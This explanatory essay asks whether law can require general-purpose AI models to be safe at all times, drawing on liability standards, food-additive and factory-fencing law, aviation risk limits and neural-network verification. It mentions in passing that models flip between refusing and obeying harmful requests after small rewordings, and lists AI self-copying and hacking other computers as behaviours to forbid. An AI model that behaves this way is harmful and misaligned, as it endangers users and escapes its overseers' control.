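# Can the law require AI systems to be safe at all times?

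## What would a duty to be safe at all times mean?

General-purpose AI models answer questions, write text and code, and carry out tasks for users. The same model may draft a contract for one person and explain a drug dose to another, and some of its answers do harm. Legislatures have begun to regulate the companies that build these models. The strictest law they could pass would require the models to be safe at all times. Whether such a law is possible depends partly on how the models work and partly on what kind of duty the word "safe" would create.

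### How a model gets its behaviour

For most of the history of AI, until deep learning, engineers built systems part by part and could usually predict what a design change would do. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, which the computer scientist submitted to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, describes a deep neural network as a circuit with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. After "Happy", for example, "birthday" is much more likely than "under". Software compares each prediction with the actual next word, adjusts the parameters to make that word slightly more probable, and repeats this across a vast body of text. Russell put the number of small adjustments in the quintillions. At the time, ChatGPT had 175 billion parameters and had trained on several hundred billion words.

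Two further phases turned this text predictor into something like an assistant. First, paid workers wrote thousands of sample conversations in pairs, one playing the user and the other the machine, and the model trained on those. Then thousands of people ranked its answers for accuracy, politeness and the avoidance of improper topics, and the system derived a measure of quality from the rankings and adjusted itself to score higher on it. Developers have since added more phases, and many models now operate other software as agents, but still nobody writes the behaviour line by line. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell describes such systems as "grown". This is awkward for lawmakers, because the model contains no line of code forbidding dangerous medical advice that an inspector could look for.

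A developer is the company that trains a model and makes it available. A deployer is a person or firm that uses the model in a product or service, and a developer that runs its own chatbot is both. Either may add safeguards, which are measures against harm. Training on human feedback is a safeguard because it teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards operate outside the model, such as filters that scan questions and answers, or monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. Russell told the senators that without feedback training ChatGPT would be prone to give improper medical advice and to help with bioweapons, and that the training reduced such answers, "although not to zero". Lawyers and engineers call the risk that remains despite safeguards the residual risk, and much of the legal argument is about who is responsible for it.

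### One injury under five standards

Suppose a developer trains a model, fits it with good safeguards and licenses it to many firms, which together run a hundred million conversations a day. About once in ten million conversations, the model gives dangerous medical advice, though nobody has tricked or misused it. One of the firms, a pharmacy chain, offers the model to customers as a health chatbot. A customer follows such advice, takes double the proper dose and ends up in hospital. The figures are invented to make the standards easy to compare.

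Lawyers separate duties of result from duties of conduct. The textbook examples come from French law. A carrier must bring its passenger to the destination unharmed, so an injury on the way is itself a breach of that duty. A doctor must treat a patient with care but does not promise a cure, so a patient who stays ill has to show what the doctor did wrong.

An absolute duty is a duty of result that allows no excuses, so the developer breaches it whenever the result is not achieved, however much care it took. In the example, the developer has broken the law, and so has the pharmacy chain if the statute covers deployers. If dangerous advice counts as a failure even when nobody acts on it, the developer breaks the law about ten times on an average day. If failures are independent, the chance of a day without any is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000, so such a day would come about once in sixty years.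 To have a 99 per cent chance of a year without failures, the developer would need a failure rate of about one in 3.6 trillion, which is about 360,000 times lower than its actual rate. If the statute counted only actual injuries, the developer would still break the law, but less often.

Strict liability looks similar, because care is no defence there either. But it only obliges the developer or deployer to pay for the harm it has caused. It does not forbid the activity. The customer receives compensation, nobody has broken the law, and the chatbot stays in service. Say that one dangerous answer in a hundred leads to an injury, and that an injury costs a million dollars on average. The bill then comes to about $36.5 million a year, and a developer that earns enough from the model can pay it indefinitely. (Actual product-liability law usually adds a condition, that the product was defective,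 and one bad answer in ten million would give lawyers plenty to argue about.)

Reasonable assurance requires justified confidence, short of certainty, that harm will not occur. An injury does not by itself show that the developer breached this duty. A regulator would look at the evidence the developer had when it released the model. The outcome may also depend on whose safety the statute covers, which a drafter could easily overlook. A customer who has one conversation a day would wait 27,000 years, on average, for a dangerous answer, so the developer can be very confident that any single user will be safe. But it can be just as confident that some member of the public will be harmed, because it expects the model to give ten dangerous answers tomorrow. The developer has therefore complied if the statute requires assurance for each user, but if it requires assurance for the public as a whole,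 the developer was in breach on the day of release, before anyone was harmed. Whether the pharmacy chain complied depends on whether it tested the model on questions about doses before it offered the chatbot to customers.

Under reasonable care, the ordinary negligence standard, a court compares what a firm did with what a reasonable firm would have done in the same position. American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*. With the figures above, *P* × *L* is a tenth of a cent per conversation. If a filter costing less than that would have caught the bad answers, the developer should have installed it. If the only remedy was to have a doctor read every reply, the developer was not negligent in omitting it, because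 that would have cost more. A developer with good safeguards has probably not breached its duty. The pharmacy chain may have breached its own, for instance if it ignored earlier complaints.

The loosest duties require only disclosure, such as publishing a safety policy or test results, or reporting serious incidents. A developer that publishes its rate of one in ten million complies with such a law. It is in breach only if it hides or misstates the figure, or fails to report an incident when required. An incident that puts one customer in hospital may fall well below the reporting threshold.

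This ranking from strict to loose is rough because it leaves out the penalty. An absolute duty with a small fine may change a developer's conduct less than strict liability with heavy damages.

### Before release or after harm

It also doesn't specify whether the duty applies before release or after harm. A rule that applies after harm lets the authorities act only once a customer has been hurt. Under a rule that applies before release, the developer can't release the chatbot until it has produced adequate evidence of safety. An absolute duty is much harder to satisfy before release, because the developer would have to prove that the chatbot will never fail, rather than answer for failures that have already happened.

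Russell has argued for acting before release. In *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1*, an interview that Bello (2024) published for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, Russell cited CrowdStrike, a security firm whose faulty software update had just disabled Windows computers around the world. He guessed that the losses were $100 billion, give or take a factor of ten. The firm's contract limited its liability to a refund, and he thought it could not have paid for the damage anyway. He concluded that liability does not deter a company when the harm exceeds what it can pay.

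Russell seems to have grown more supportive of liability since then. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a written summary of a webinar he gave that January, reports that he made a strong case for it, arguing that liable companies need insurance and insurers demand safety processes. He still wanted approval before release for the gravest behaviours.

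### Three senses of "can"

Someone who asks whether the law can require AI systems to be safe at all times may mean any of three things.

One question is whether a legislature can write the duty into valid law in words that a court could apply. Legislatures have long created offences and liabilities that apply regardless of how much care someone took, so strictness alone is not much of an obstacle, but it is difficult to define what counts as safe.

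At the failure rate and volume in the example, no developer could meet a duty to be safe at all times. That does not make the statute void or pointless, but it would work as a ban on the product if the penalties were severe and as a tax if they were light.

In the remaining sense, which is political and practical, the question is whether such a law could win enough votes and whether a regulator would have the staff, access and backing to enforce it. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports Russell's belief that the head of each main AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would take the company's place and investors would remove its chief. If Russell is right, executives have as much reason to fight a law that binds only some of them as to want one that binds them all at once.

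The three questions can have different answers. In much of the public debate over AI regulation, one side argues about whether a rule can be obeyed, and the other responds by arguing about whether it can be enacted.

### Russell and the burden of proof

Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a US Senate forum that December, proposed as a basic principle that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before they release them. He added that governments already treat nuclear power, aviation and medicines this way.

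He then conceded that "safe" is at present "too general and ill-defined a requirement". He told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that safety is easy to define for an aircraft, which should not touch the ground unless somebody wants it to, but harder for a general AI system, which has countless uses and as many ways of doing damage. Medicines have to be safe and effective for the condition a doctor prescribes them for, but he admitted in the interview with Bello that it is hard to name an equivalent for a general-purpose model. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) said that safety also varies with context and culture.

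In his 2023 statement, Russell therefore proposed the narrower idea that the law could, at a minimum, demand proof that a system will not exhibit certain obviously unacceptable behaviours. His examples were a system copying itself, breaking into other computers, divulging classified information, and defaming real people. The provider of a system that did any of these would have to withdraw it from the market at once and might be fined. Russell stated that a system could meet this requirement and still do harm.

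This is much narrower than a duty to be safe at all times. It applies an absolute duty only to a short list of behaviours, and it doesn't protect the pharmacy's customer, because bad advice about doses is not on the list. A list also doesn't fully solve the problem of definition. Whether a statement defames someone depends on whether it is true and on which country's law applies, so defamation depends on context nearly as much as safety does. In his 2024 talk, Russell said that violations should ideally be clear enough to detect automatically. Defamation is not among the examples he gave there or among those he gave Handelsblatt, which add impersonating a human being.

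In the 2024 talk, Russell said the industry's main answer is that any rule requiring a "high confidence statement" about safety is too difficult to comply with. He said the companies add that China will take over if the rule goes through. Stellar Moments gives a blunter version from the webinar, in which the companies say they do not know how to comply with any requirement on risk, so nobody may impose one. Russell replied there that the makers of nuclear power stations, medicines, buildings or aeroplanes would not get far with that argument. He told Bello that a drug regulator tells a company that makes this argument to come back when it can show what the law requires.

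Russell compares AI companies to an imaginary aviation industry that bred ever larger birds instead of building machines, then applied for a licence to carry passengers. The regulator objects that the birds keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean. The breeders reply that they cannot offer guarantees because they do not know how the birds work. Russell accepts that AI companies cannot offer guarantees either, but he argues that this is a result of the technology they chose, and that the public has no obligation to accommodate their choice.

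This account of the industry's position comes from an opponent, Russell, who attributes it to the companies in general. At least one chief executive now sounds different. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, writing as the head of Anthropic, says that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers install and how they test them, and he proposes principles for legislation. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on an article Russell wrote for the Guardian, says that Amodei had suggested requiring safety certificates for models that reach a given level of capability, and that Russell considered this close to his own scheme. But Russell rejected Amodei's idea of slowing progress to allow time for safety work. He argued that a new aircraft enters service when it has its certificate, even if that takes more than a year.

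Russell and the companies he describes therefore agree that developers cannot currently give strong guarantees of safety. ITU's *AI Governance Day*, a report from the United Nations telecommunications agency, records Russell himself pointing out that the opacity of the models makes it hard to apply the standards of aviation and medicine to them. The companies conclude that the law should not require guarantees, while Russell concludes that the product should not be on sale. A legislature may prohibit what nobody can yet do safely, so developers' inability to comply does not settle which conclusion is right. That depends on how bad the harm could be and how much people would lose by waiting, which is more for models already in wide use than for an aircraft that has never flown.

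Russell's precedents also support less than an absolute duty. Regulators approve medicines with known side effects, and Russell told Bello that the engineering calculations behind tall buildings are "never perfect". His figure for acceptable risk varies even for the worst case, human extinction. He told Handelsblatt that the acceptable risk is presumably zero, while the summary of his webinar from the same month gives a limit of perhaps one in 100 million per year.

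## Have other industries been held to absolute safety?

Some laws have required more safety than the rules for Russell's examples, medicines and tall buildings. Since 1958 the American government has had to refuse any food additive that causes cancer, however small the risk. For more than a century, British factory owners had to fence dangerous machinery even where a fence made the machine useless. Courts enforced both duties as written. Their later history is more relevant to AI than the fact that they existed.

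### A ban with no exception for small risks

In the 1950s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of food and medicines, allowed small residues of the pesticide Aramite in food, although it was a known carcinogen. Representative James Delaney wanted the door to such chemicals "slammed shut and locked". The food additives law of 1958 adopted his wording, which is reproduced in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a ruling on pesticides by the Ninth Circuit appeal court. Officials may not treat an additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals that swallow it, or if other appropriate tests show that it causes cancer. Congress passed a nearly identical clause for colourings in 1960. Arthur Flemming, the secretary responsible for the FDA, told Congress that nobody could name a safe dose of a carcinogen, so officials had no basis for choosing one. Officials could use their judgment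 in deciding whether a substance caused cancer, but if they decided that it did, the ban was automatic.

By the 1980s toxicologists were quantifying such risks. In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had calculated a lifetime cancer risk of at most one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA called this effectively no risk and relied on the maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit accepted the figures and agreed that the risks were trivial. By one estimate the court cited, eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a natural carcinogen, every 250 days would carry nine times the risk of the red dye. The court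 still ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance", because Congress had allowed no exception for trivial risks.

The judges also saw that the rule could make people less safe, because it absolutely barred only carcinogens. A manufacturer that had to give up a dye with a one-in-20-million risk of cancer could lawfully switch to one that was toxic in some other way, with a one-in-10-million risk. They still found Congress's choice understandable, because cancer alarmed the public, Congress could correct any mistake itself, and colours seemed easy to give up. One congresswoman had told a hearing that "we" liked bright lipsticks but would rather do without the shades that couldn't be made safely.

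Pesticides were harder to give up. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed four of them as carcinogens, including one that it allowed in raisins and tomato products. It refused to withdraw its permission because it judged the risk negligible. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, that generally meant an added lifetime risk of one in a million or less. The Ninth Circuit applied the clause literally and set the EPA's decision aside. When the Supreme Court let that ruling stand in 1993, the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* reported that at least 32 pesticides might have to go. William Reilly, who had led the EPA, had warned that more harmful ones could replace them. The clause also covered processed food but not raw food, so a grower could lawfully use a pesticide on fresh tomatoes even if it would make sauce from them illegal.

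In 1996, Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause through the Food Quality Protection Act, as Cross recounts in *The Consequences of Consensus*. Under the new standard, a residue is safe if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's total exposure to it, which is close to what the previous section called reasonable assurance. The change partly relaxed the law, but the new standard also covers raw food and normally adds a tenfold safety margin for infants and children.

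Congress had retreated earlier over saccharin, which in 1977 was the only artificial sweetener on the American market. The FDA moved to ban it after it caused tumours in rats. Before the year ended, Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead.

The clause for colours is still in force. In January 2025 the FDA applied it to Red No. 3, a bright dye common in sweets, and revoked its approval for food and swallowed medicines. High doses cause tumours in male rats through a hormonal mechanism that, according to the FDA, does not occur in humans, but the clause makes no exception for such cases. Food manufacturers have until January 2027 to reformulate. The ban was slow to arrive. The dye was still on a provisional list, awaiting a final decision, when the D.C. Circuit ruled in 1987. Shaheen notes that the FDA banned it from cosmetics in 1990, 35 years before the food ban, and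 that the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, petitioned for a complete ban in 2022.

The reach of such a ban also depends on laboratory methods. A 1995 Justice Department opinion, which the Medical and Public Health Law Site (1995) reproduces, concerned a related rule that allows carcinogenic drugs in livestock if they leave "no residue" in the meat. The department concluded that the FDA may not declare meat free of residue when a test detects some, even if the amount poses no significant risk. A drug that has not changed can therefore become illegal when tests become more sensitive. More testing can also extend the ban to more substances. The cosmetics industry told the D.C. Circuit that scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958 and 37 by 1978, along with more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals.

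### A grindstone that nobody could use

The British case concerned the Factories Act 1937, which required employers to fence securely every dangerous part of a machine. In November 1951, Frost, a fitter with 25 years' experience, was grinding a small piece of metal at a steelworks near Chester. The metal flicked forward and crushed his thumb against the grinding wheel, which was turning at 1,450 revolutions a minute. A hood covered the top and back of the wheel but left six or seven inches exposed for grinding, as was usual on such machines.

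The trial judge thought this fencing was sufficient, since a wheel inside a complete cover would be "no use as a machine". The Court of Appeal disagreed by two votes to one in *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* (1954). The dissenting judge, Lord Justice Somervell, could not believe that Parliament had meant to prohibit grindstones. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, sided with Frost in *John Summers & Sons Ld. v Frost* (1955). According to LawTeacher's summary of the ruling, *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* (2018), the duty to fence was absolute, and the employer had to pay.

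Even so, the duty applied only to dangerous parts, and deciding what was dangerous took judgment. According to the case note *John Summers and Sons Ltd v Frost*, the Lords kept a test from 1897 under which a part is dangerous if people can reasonably expect it to cause injury in the ordinary course of affairs, allowing for lapses by workers. Under both this duty and the Delaney Clause, officials or judges decide whether the rule applies, and if it does, they may not weigh safety against other concerns.

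Hansard's *The Factories Act 1961, Section 14(2)* records a 1963 House of Lords debate that shows how the law allowed British industry to go on grinding metal. Viscount Hailsham, answering for the government, recalled a 1919 case about a circular saw. The court had held that the employer must fence the saw even if that made it unusable, since the wood needs a gap of about two inches to pass through. Ministers later used regulations to relax the duty to what was practicable. Hailsham thought grindstones and lathes needed specific rules for the same reason. Parliament itself had made an exception in 1937 for machines such as power presses, allowing a device that automatically kept the operator out of the danger area.

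Judges had meanwhile narrowed the duty. In 1946 the Lords refused damages to a woman hit in the eye by a splinter from a woodworking machine, because a fence is meant to keep the worker out, not to keep the machine's products in. In 1962 they refused damages to a man whose hand was thrown aside when his tool, not his hand, touched the jaws of a lathe. Lord Denning told the House that the law was "illogical, inconsistent and absurd" and wanted the full duty restored. Lord Reid agreed that something had to change, but said that the Act existed to prevent accidents and that compensation was second best. Employers and inspectors needed practical guidance on which machines to fence, which a general command to fence against flying fragments would not give them.

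Hailsham also objected that breach of the duty was a crime, with a fine of up to £300. He thought it dishonest for Parliament to help injured workers win damages by creating a crime it could not justify. On paper the law prohibited ordinary grindstones, for example, but employers kept using them and were liable when one injured somebody, so the prohibition worked much like strict liability.

Detailed rules for grinding wheels came sixteen years after Frost's victory. Oldridge (1971), in *know the law*, a column in a haulage trade magazine, explained that larger wheels now had to be marked with their maximum speed. Hansard's *Abrasive Wheels Regulations* (1971) shows that the Chief Inspector of Factories was already issuing exemptions from the rule on training the people who mounted the wheels.

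By then a committee under Lord Robens was reviewing the whole system. In its 1972 report, according to History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens*, the committee criticised the law for concentrating on guarding machinery and found that only one in six reported factory accidents involved a breach of a specific regulation. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 then gave employers a general duty to ensure safety, but only "so far as is reasonably practicable".

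The old fencing duty lasted until the 1990s, when *The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1992* (1992) replaced it in stages. Under the current version, *The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* (1998), an employer must enclose a dangerous part with fixed guards as far as is practicable, then fit other guards as far as is practicable, and then provide aids such as push-sticks. In 2013 Parliament also changed the rules on compensation so that, with few exceptions, a worker in Frost's position must now prove negligence. The *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013) justify the change on the ground that employers were paying for accidents despite having done everything reasonable.

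### How much precaution is enough

The usual reading of "reasonably practicable" comes from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 case about a miner who died when an unsupported stretch of underground roadway gave way. Lord Justice Asquith described weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. An employer may omit a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk, and must prove that they are.

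The British test is stricter than Learned Hand's formula, under which a firm can skip a precaution that costs more than the harm it would prevent. The pharmacy chatbot's expected harm was a tenth of a cent per conversation. Suppose a filter would prevent all of it for two tenths of a cent. The firm could leave the filter out under Hand's formula, but would probably have to install it under the British test, because a cost of twice the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. No statute fixes the ratio, but British regulators have mentioned factors of up to three for risks to workers and up to ten for high risks to the public in their guidance on nuclear sites.

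The European Commission thought this was still too lenient on employers. A 1989 European directive required employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work", and the Commission sued the United Kingdom for limiting that duty to what was reasonably practicable. According to Old Square Chambers' *Being Reasonable* (2020), the British government answered that an employer had no defence unless it had done everything reasonably practicable. The government also argued that an absolute duty would be unrealistic. *The "reasonably practicable" clause* (2007), an article in the trade union publication HESA Newsletter, conceded that this argument raised a real question but did not think it settled the matter. Another article in the newsletter objected that the British test put a price on a human life.

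The Commission lost in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007). The European Court of Justice held that the directive did not require liability without fault, and found that the Commission had not explained what the duty demanded of an employer apart from liability after an accident. Extracts in the Global Health and Human Rights Database show that the two sides differed little about prevention. The Commission accepted that employers need not provide a workplace with zero risk, but argued chiefly that they should remain responsible if an accident happened. Although it attacked the qualifier in the name of an absolute duty, it wanted something closer to strict liability.

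The ruling did not fully endorse the British test, since the Commission lost partly by arguing its case badly. McDonald notes in *Being reasonable* that the court's adviser, Advocate General Mengozzi, recommended dismissing the case but had doubts about a defence that went beyond what was technically feasible.

### Laws that say "safe"

Judges have read some safety statutes as allowing some risk, even where the wording sounds absolute. The best-known American example is the Supreme Court's 1980 decision on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one, reasoning that nobody knew of a safe level. Its statute required it to ensure, as far as feasible, that no employee would suffer material damage to health, even after a working lifetime of exposure.

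The Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that "safe" does not mean free of risk, observing that few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. Before tightening the limit, the agency had to show that the existing one left a significant risk. Stevens did not set a figure for significant risk, but he gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not count as significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour well might. The agency gathered more evidence and adopted the limit of one part per million in 1987.

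That year the D.C. Circuit held that the "ample margin of safety" in the Clean Air Act did not mean a world without risk, as it recalled in *Public Citizen*. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, it interpreted nuclear law, which requires "adequate protection" of the public. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule seemed to let the commission consider cost whenever it ordered changes to an existing reactor. The court held that the commission may not consider cost in deciding what protection is adequate, but may do so when asking for more. It added that adequate protection need not mean zero risk. A reactor operator therefore cannot plead expense as a British employer can, but it may lawfully run a reactor with some chance of a serious accident.

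Of the three statutes, the court read only the colour additives clause as an absolute rule that year. It was willing to tolerate small risks under the other two, and it said the dyes' risks would also have been acceptable if Congress had allowed an exception. The results differed because "safe" and "adequate" require a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, whereas the Delaney Clause imposes a ban once a specified finding is made. An American court would therefore probably read a bare requirement that AI models be "safe" as allowing some risk. Adding "at all times" would make the duty continuous, but it would not settle how safe a model has to be. A legislature that wanted an absolute duty would have to specify the result it was forbidding.

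### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators have put a number on acceptable risk. Rules for large aircraft in the United States and Europe require that any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable", and official guidance puts this at about one in a billion per flight hour. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, give flight control as an example of a function that must meet this standard. They want public authorities to set a maximum failure rate for AI systems too, and note that no major AI framework contains one.

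Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion limit from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents were due to failures in the aircraft's own systems, or one per ten million hours. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures this serious, and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

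The limit thus applies to each type of failure, and an aircraft as a whole may carry a hundred times that risk. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year and only just met the standard could average about five catastrophic system failures a year. Actual airliners do better, but the standard still permits failures that an absolute duty would forbid.

Nobody could confirm the figure with test flights, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If a system fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup fails equally often, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This method works only when the failure rates are known and the backups are independent. Software does not wear out, so aviation relies on a strict development standard for it, DO-178. Levy and Perl state that no airliner has crashed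 because of a failure in software certified under DO-178, but that depends on what counts as a failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software followed a dangerous specification and pushed the nose down after false readings from a single sensor.

### Where absolute duties have lasted

These cases suggest that an absolute duty lasts when the thing it forbids is narrow, easy to detect and easy to do without. The Delaney Clause is the closest to a controlled test, because almost the same words applied to dyes, a sweetener and pesticides, and laboratory tests could identify the carcinogen in each case. Congress has kept the ban for dyes for more than sixty years. It suspended the ban on saccharin in the same year the FDA proposed it, and exempted pesticides four years after a court enforced the clause. The products differed in how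 much people would have missed them, but also in their political support, since farmers and food companies have more votes behind them than dye makers. I would not expect three cases to show which difference explains the outcomes.

The British duty to fence dangerous machinery fits this pattern less well. A missing guard is easy to see, but factories could not do without saws and grindstones. The duty still remained law for generations because ministers exempted some machines, judges narrowed its scope, and employers could afford the damages. A legislature may therefore keep an absolute duty that forbids something people need, while everyone works around it. American carmakers' resistance to emission limits and airbags also suggests that manufacturers are poor judges of what is indispensable or impossible.

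Ease of detection makes a ban enforceable, but as instruments improve, it also lets the ban expand to products that nobody meant to prohibit.

A general-purpose AI model can cause a wider range of harms than a lipstick dye, and those harms are harder to detect in advance. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that such models can pose threats through their underlying capabilities, whatever use the developer intended. Once a dye has caused tumours in a sound test, the finding holds for every batch. A model's behaviour is less stable. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time after small changes in wording. Aviation's calculations also treat failures as random, whereas some users deliberately try to make a model fail.

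Russell's short list of forbidden behaviours does better on two of the three counts. A rule against a model copying itself to other computers is fairly narrow, and few customers would miss the ability. But while a food company can take Red No. 3 out of a sweet and keep selling the sweet, a developer cannot remove a behaviour from a model as completely, because training and filters may only make it rarer. If the model breaks the rule, Russell would have the developer withdraw the whole model, including everything its users depend on. Congress faced that kind of loss with saccharin and pesticides, and it changed the law both times.

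## Can a developer prove that a model will never cause harm?

A developer that could lose a model over one forbidden act would want the strongest evidence, before release, that the act cannot happen. A mathematical proof would provide it, because a proof covers every case, including those that nobody thought to test. Engineers have such proofs for some ordinary software. In 2009 an Australian team proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, behaves as its specification requires. Nobody has done the same for a general-purpose AI model, and the first difficulty is the specification.

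### Writing down what harm is

A proof needs a precise statement to prove. In the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse, Russell and colleagues say that formalising the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would take a very detailed model of the world, because the effect of advice depends on facts outside the conversation.

Suppose two customers, one healthy and one with liver disease, ask the pharmacy's chatbot how much paracetamol they can take in a day. The usual limit for a healthy adult is four grams, but that much can be dangerous for someone with liver disease. If both customers type the same words and neither mentions their health, the model can't tell them apart, so it must either withhold the usual figure from the healthy customer or risk harming the ill one. It could ask about liver disease first, but some people don't know they have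 it. A model that must never harm anyone therefore has to withhold every answer that could harm anyone who might ask, so it could answer very few questions.

A model that refused every question would be useless, but it could meet the duty, depending on how the legislature words the statute. If harm includes the results of withholding help, for instance from a parent whose child has just swallowed a packet of tablets, refusing everything also breaches the duty, and no model can comply.

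A drafter could choose a standard that is easier to check. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule against advice that the model "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can reliably tell what an opaque network believes, and a model that was confidently wrong would comply. Another option is a proxy, such as a rule that the chatbot may never state a dose above the figure in an official table. A computer can check that, so a developer could at least try to prove that the model follows the rule. But the rule would not protect the customer with liver disease, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy which tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once developers optimise a system to satisfy it.

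### Proving a property of a network

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define verification for a network *f*, a set *X* of possible inputs and a property ψ that the output should have. Verifying the network means showing that ψ(*f*(*x*)) holds for every *x* in *X*. A test checks one input at a time, whereas a verifier considers the whole set, usually by searching for a counterexample, which is an input in *X* whose output lacks the property. Showing that no counterexample exists proves the property.

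Verifying a neural network can require an enormous search. In many networks, each neuron outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. Each neuron therefore has two states, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. The network reduces to a simple linear formula within each combination, but there are far too many combinations to check one by one. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete. It therefore belongs to a large family of search problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast on every case as the problems grow. Their proof shows how to convert a logic puzzle, made of statements that may be true or false, into a network, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also be fast on all such puzzles.

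The theorem concerns the hardest cases and sets no minimum time for any particular network. One benchmark in a yearly contest for verification tools consists of 100 of these converted puzzles, each with up to 100 true-or-false variables. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the tool that came second overall solved all 100.

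Katz and colleagues tested their own method on 45 neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, such as a sharp left turn. One of the ten properties they checked is that when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with less than two minutes allowed for each. The property held in 139 cases, and the tools found a counterexample in each of the other 47.

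Modern tools gain much of their speed by calculating a range that is certain to contain the output, instead of the output itself. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Let *x* and *y* each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes *x* + *y*, another computes *x* − *y*, and a third adds the two results. The total is 2*x*, so it lies between −2 and 2. A crude method places each of the first two neurons between −2 and 2, but ignores that they share inputs, so it places the total between −4 and 4. That range is correct but twice as wide as necessary, and a range that is too wide may fail to prove a property that is true. The excess tends to grow with every layer. Better methods track the shared inputs, but they use a lot of memory.

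Levy and Perl put the practical limit for exact proofs at a few thousand neurons. Tools in the 2026 competition have passed that limit, at least for simple properties. The winning tool proved all 194 properties in a benchmark whose networks have up to 37 million parameters. Those networks perform tasks such as estimating where a record sits in a database, and a typical property is that the estimate stays within a set distance of the truth. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. For one image-recognition benchmark, the designers shrank their transformers to about 70,000 parameters.

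Another benchmark, closer to the pharmacy case, tests a small network that classifies sentences such as medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the network, which has 128 hidden neurons, sorts that list into one of two classes. The verifier has to prove that every point in a region around the sentence, meant to contain its paraphrases, ends up in the right class. Of 1,080 such regions, the two leading tools proved this for 418 and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not match any real sentence. The proofs are also limited, because they cover the small network but not the language model that produced the numbers.

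Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, went further and certified whole outputs of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They knew of no earlier result of this kind for a model that size. They tried to prove that the model's most likely next word stays the same when the numbers encoding the prompt shift slightly. They succeeded for 98 per cent of 50 prompts at the smallest shift they tried, and for 40 per cent at a shift four times as large. By their calibration, even the larger shift is about 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different word, so the certified region contains no other prompt that a user could type.

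The GPT-2 certificates also fall short of full proofs, because they depend on an error estimate that Zhang and colleagues made by sampling and then multiplied by a safety factor. When the factor was 1.5, deliberate attacks overturned two of the certified cases, so the researchers raised the factor to 2. The ChatGPT that Russell described to the senators had about 1,400 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and showing that a model's next word is stable does not show that its advice is harmless.

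### Theorems about all programs

Some writers argue that a proof of safety is impossible in principle, usually citing a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. Under this theorem, no method can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

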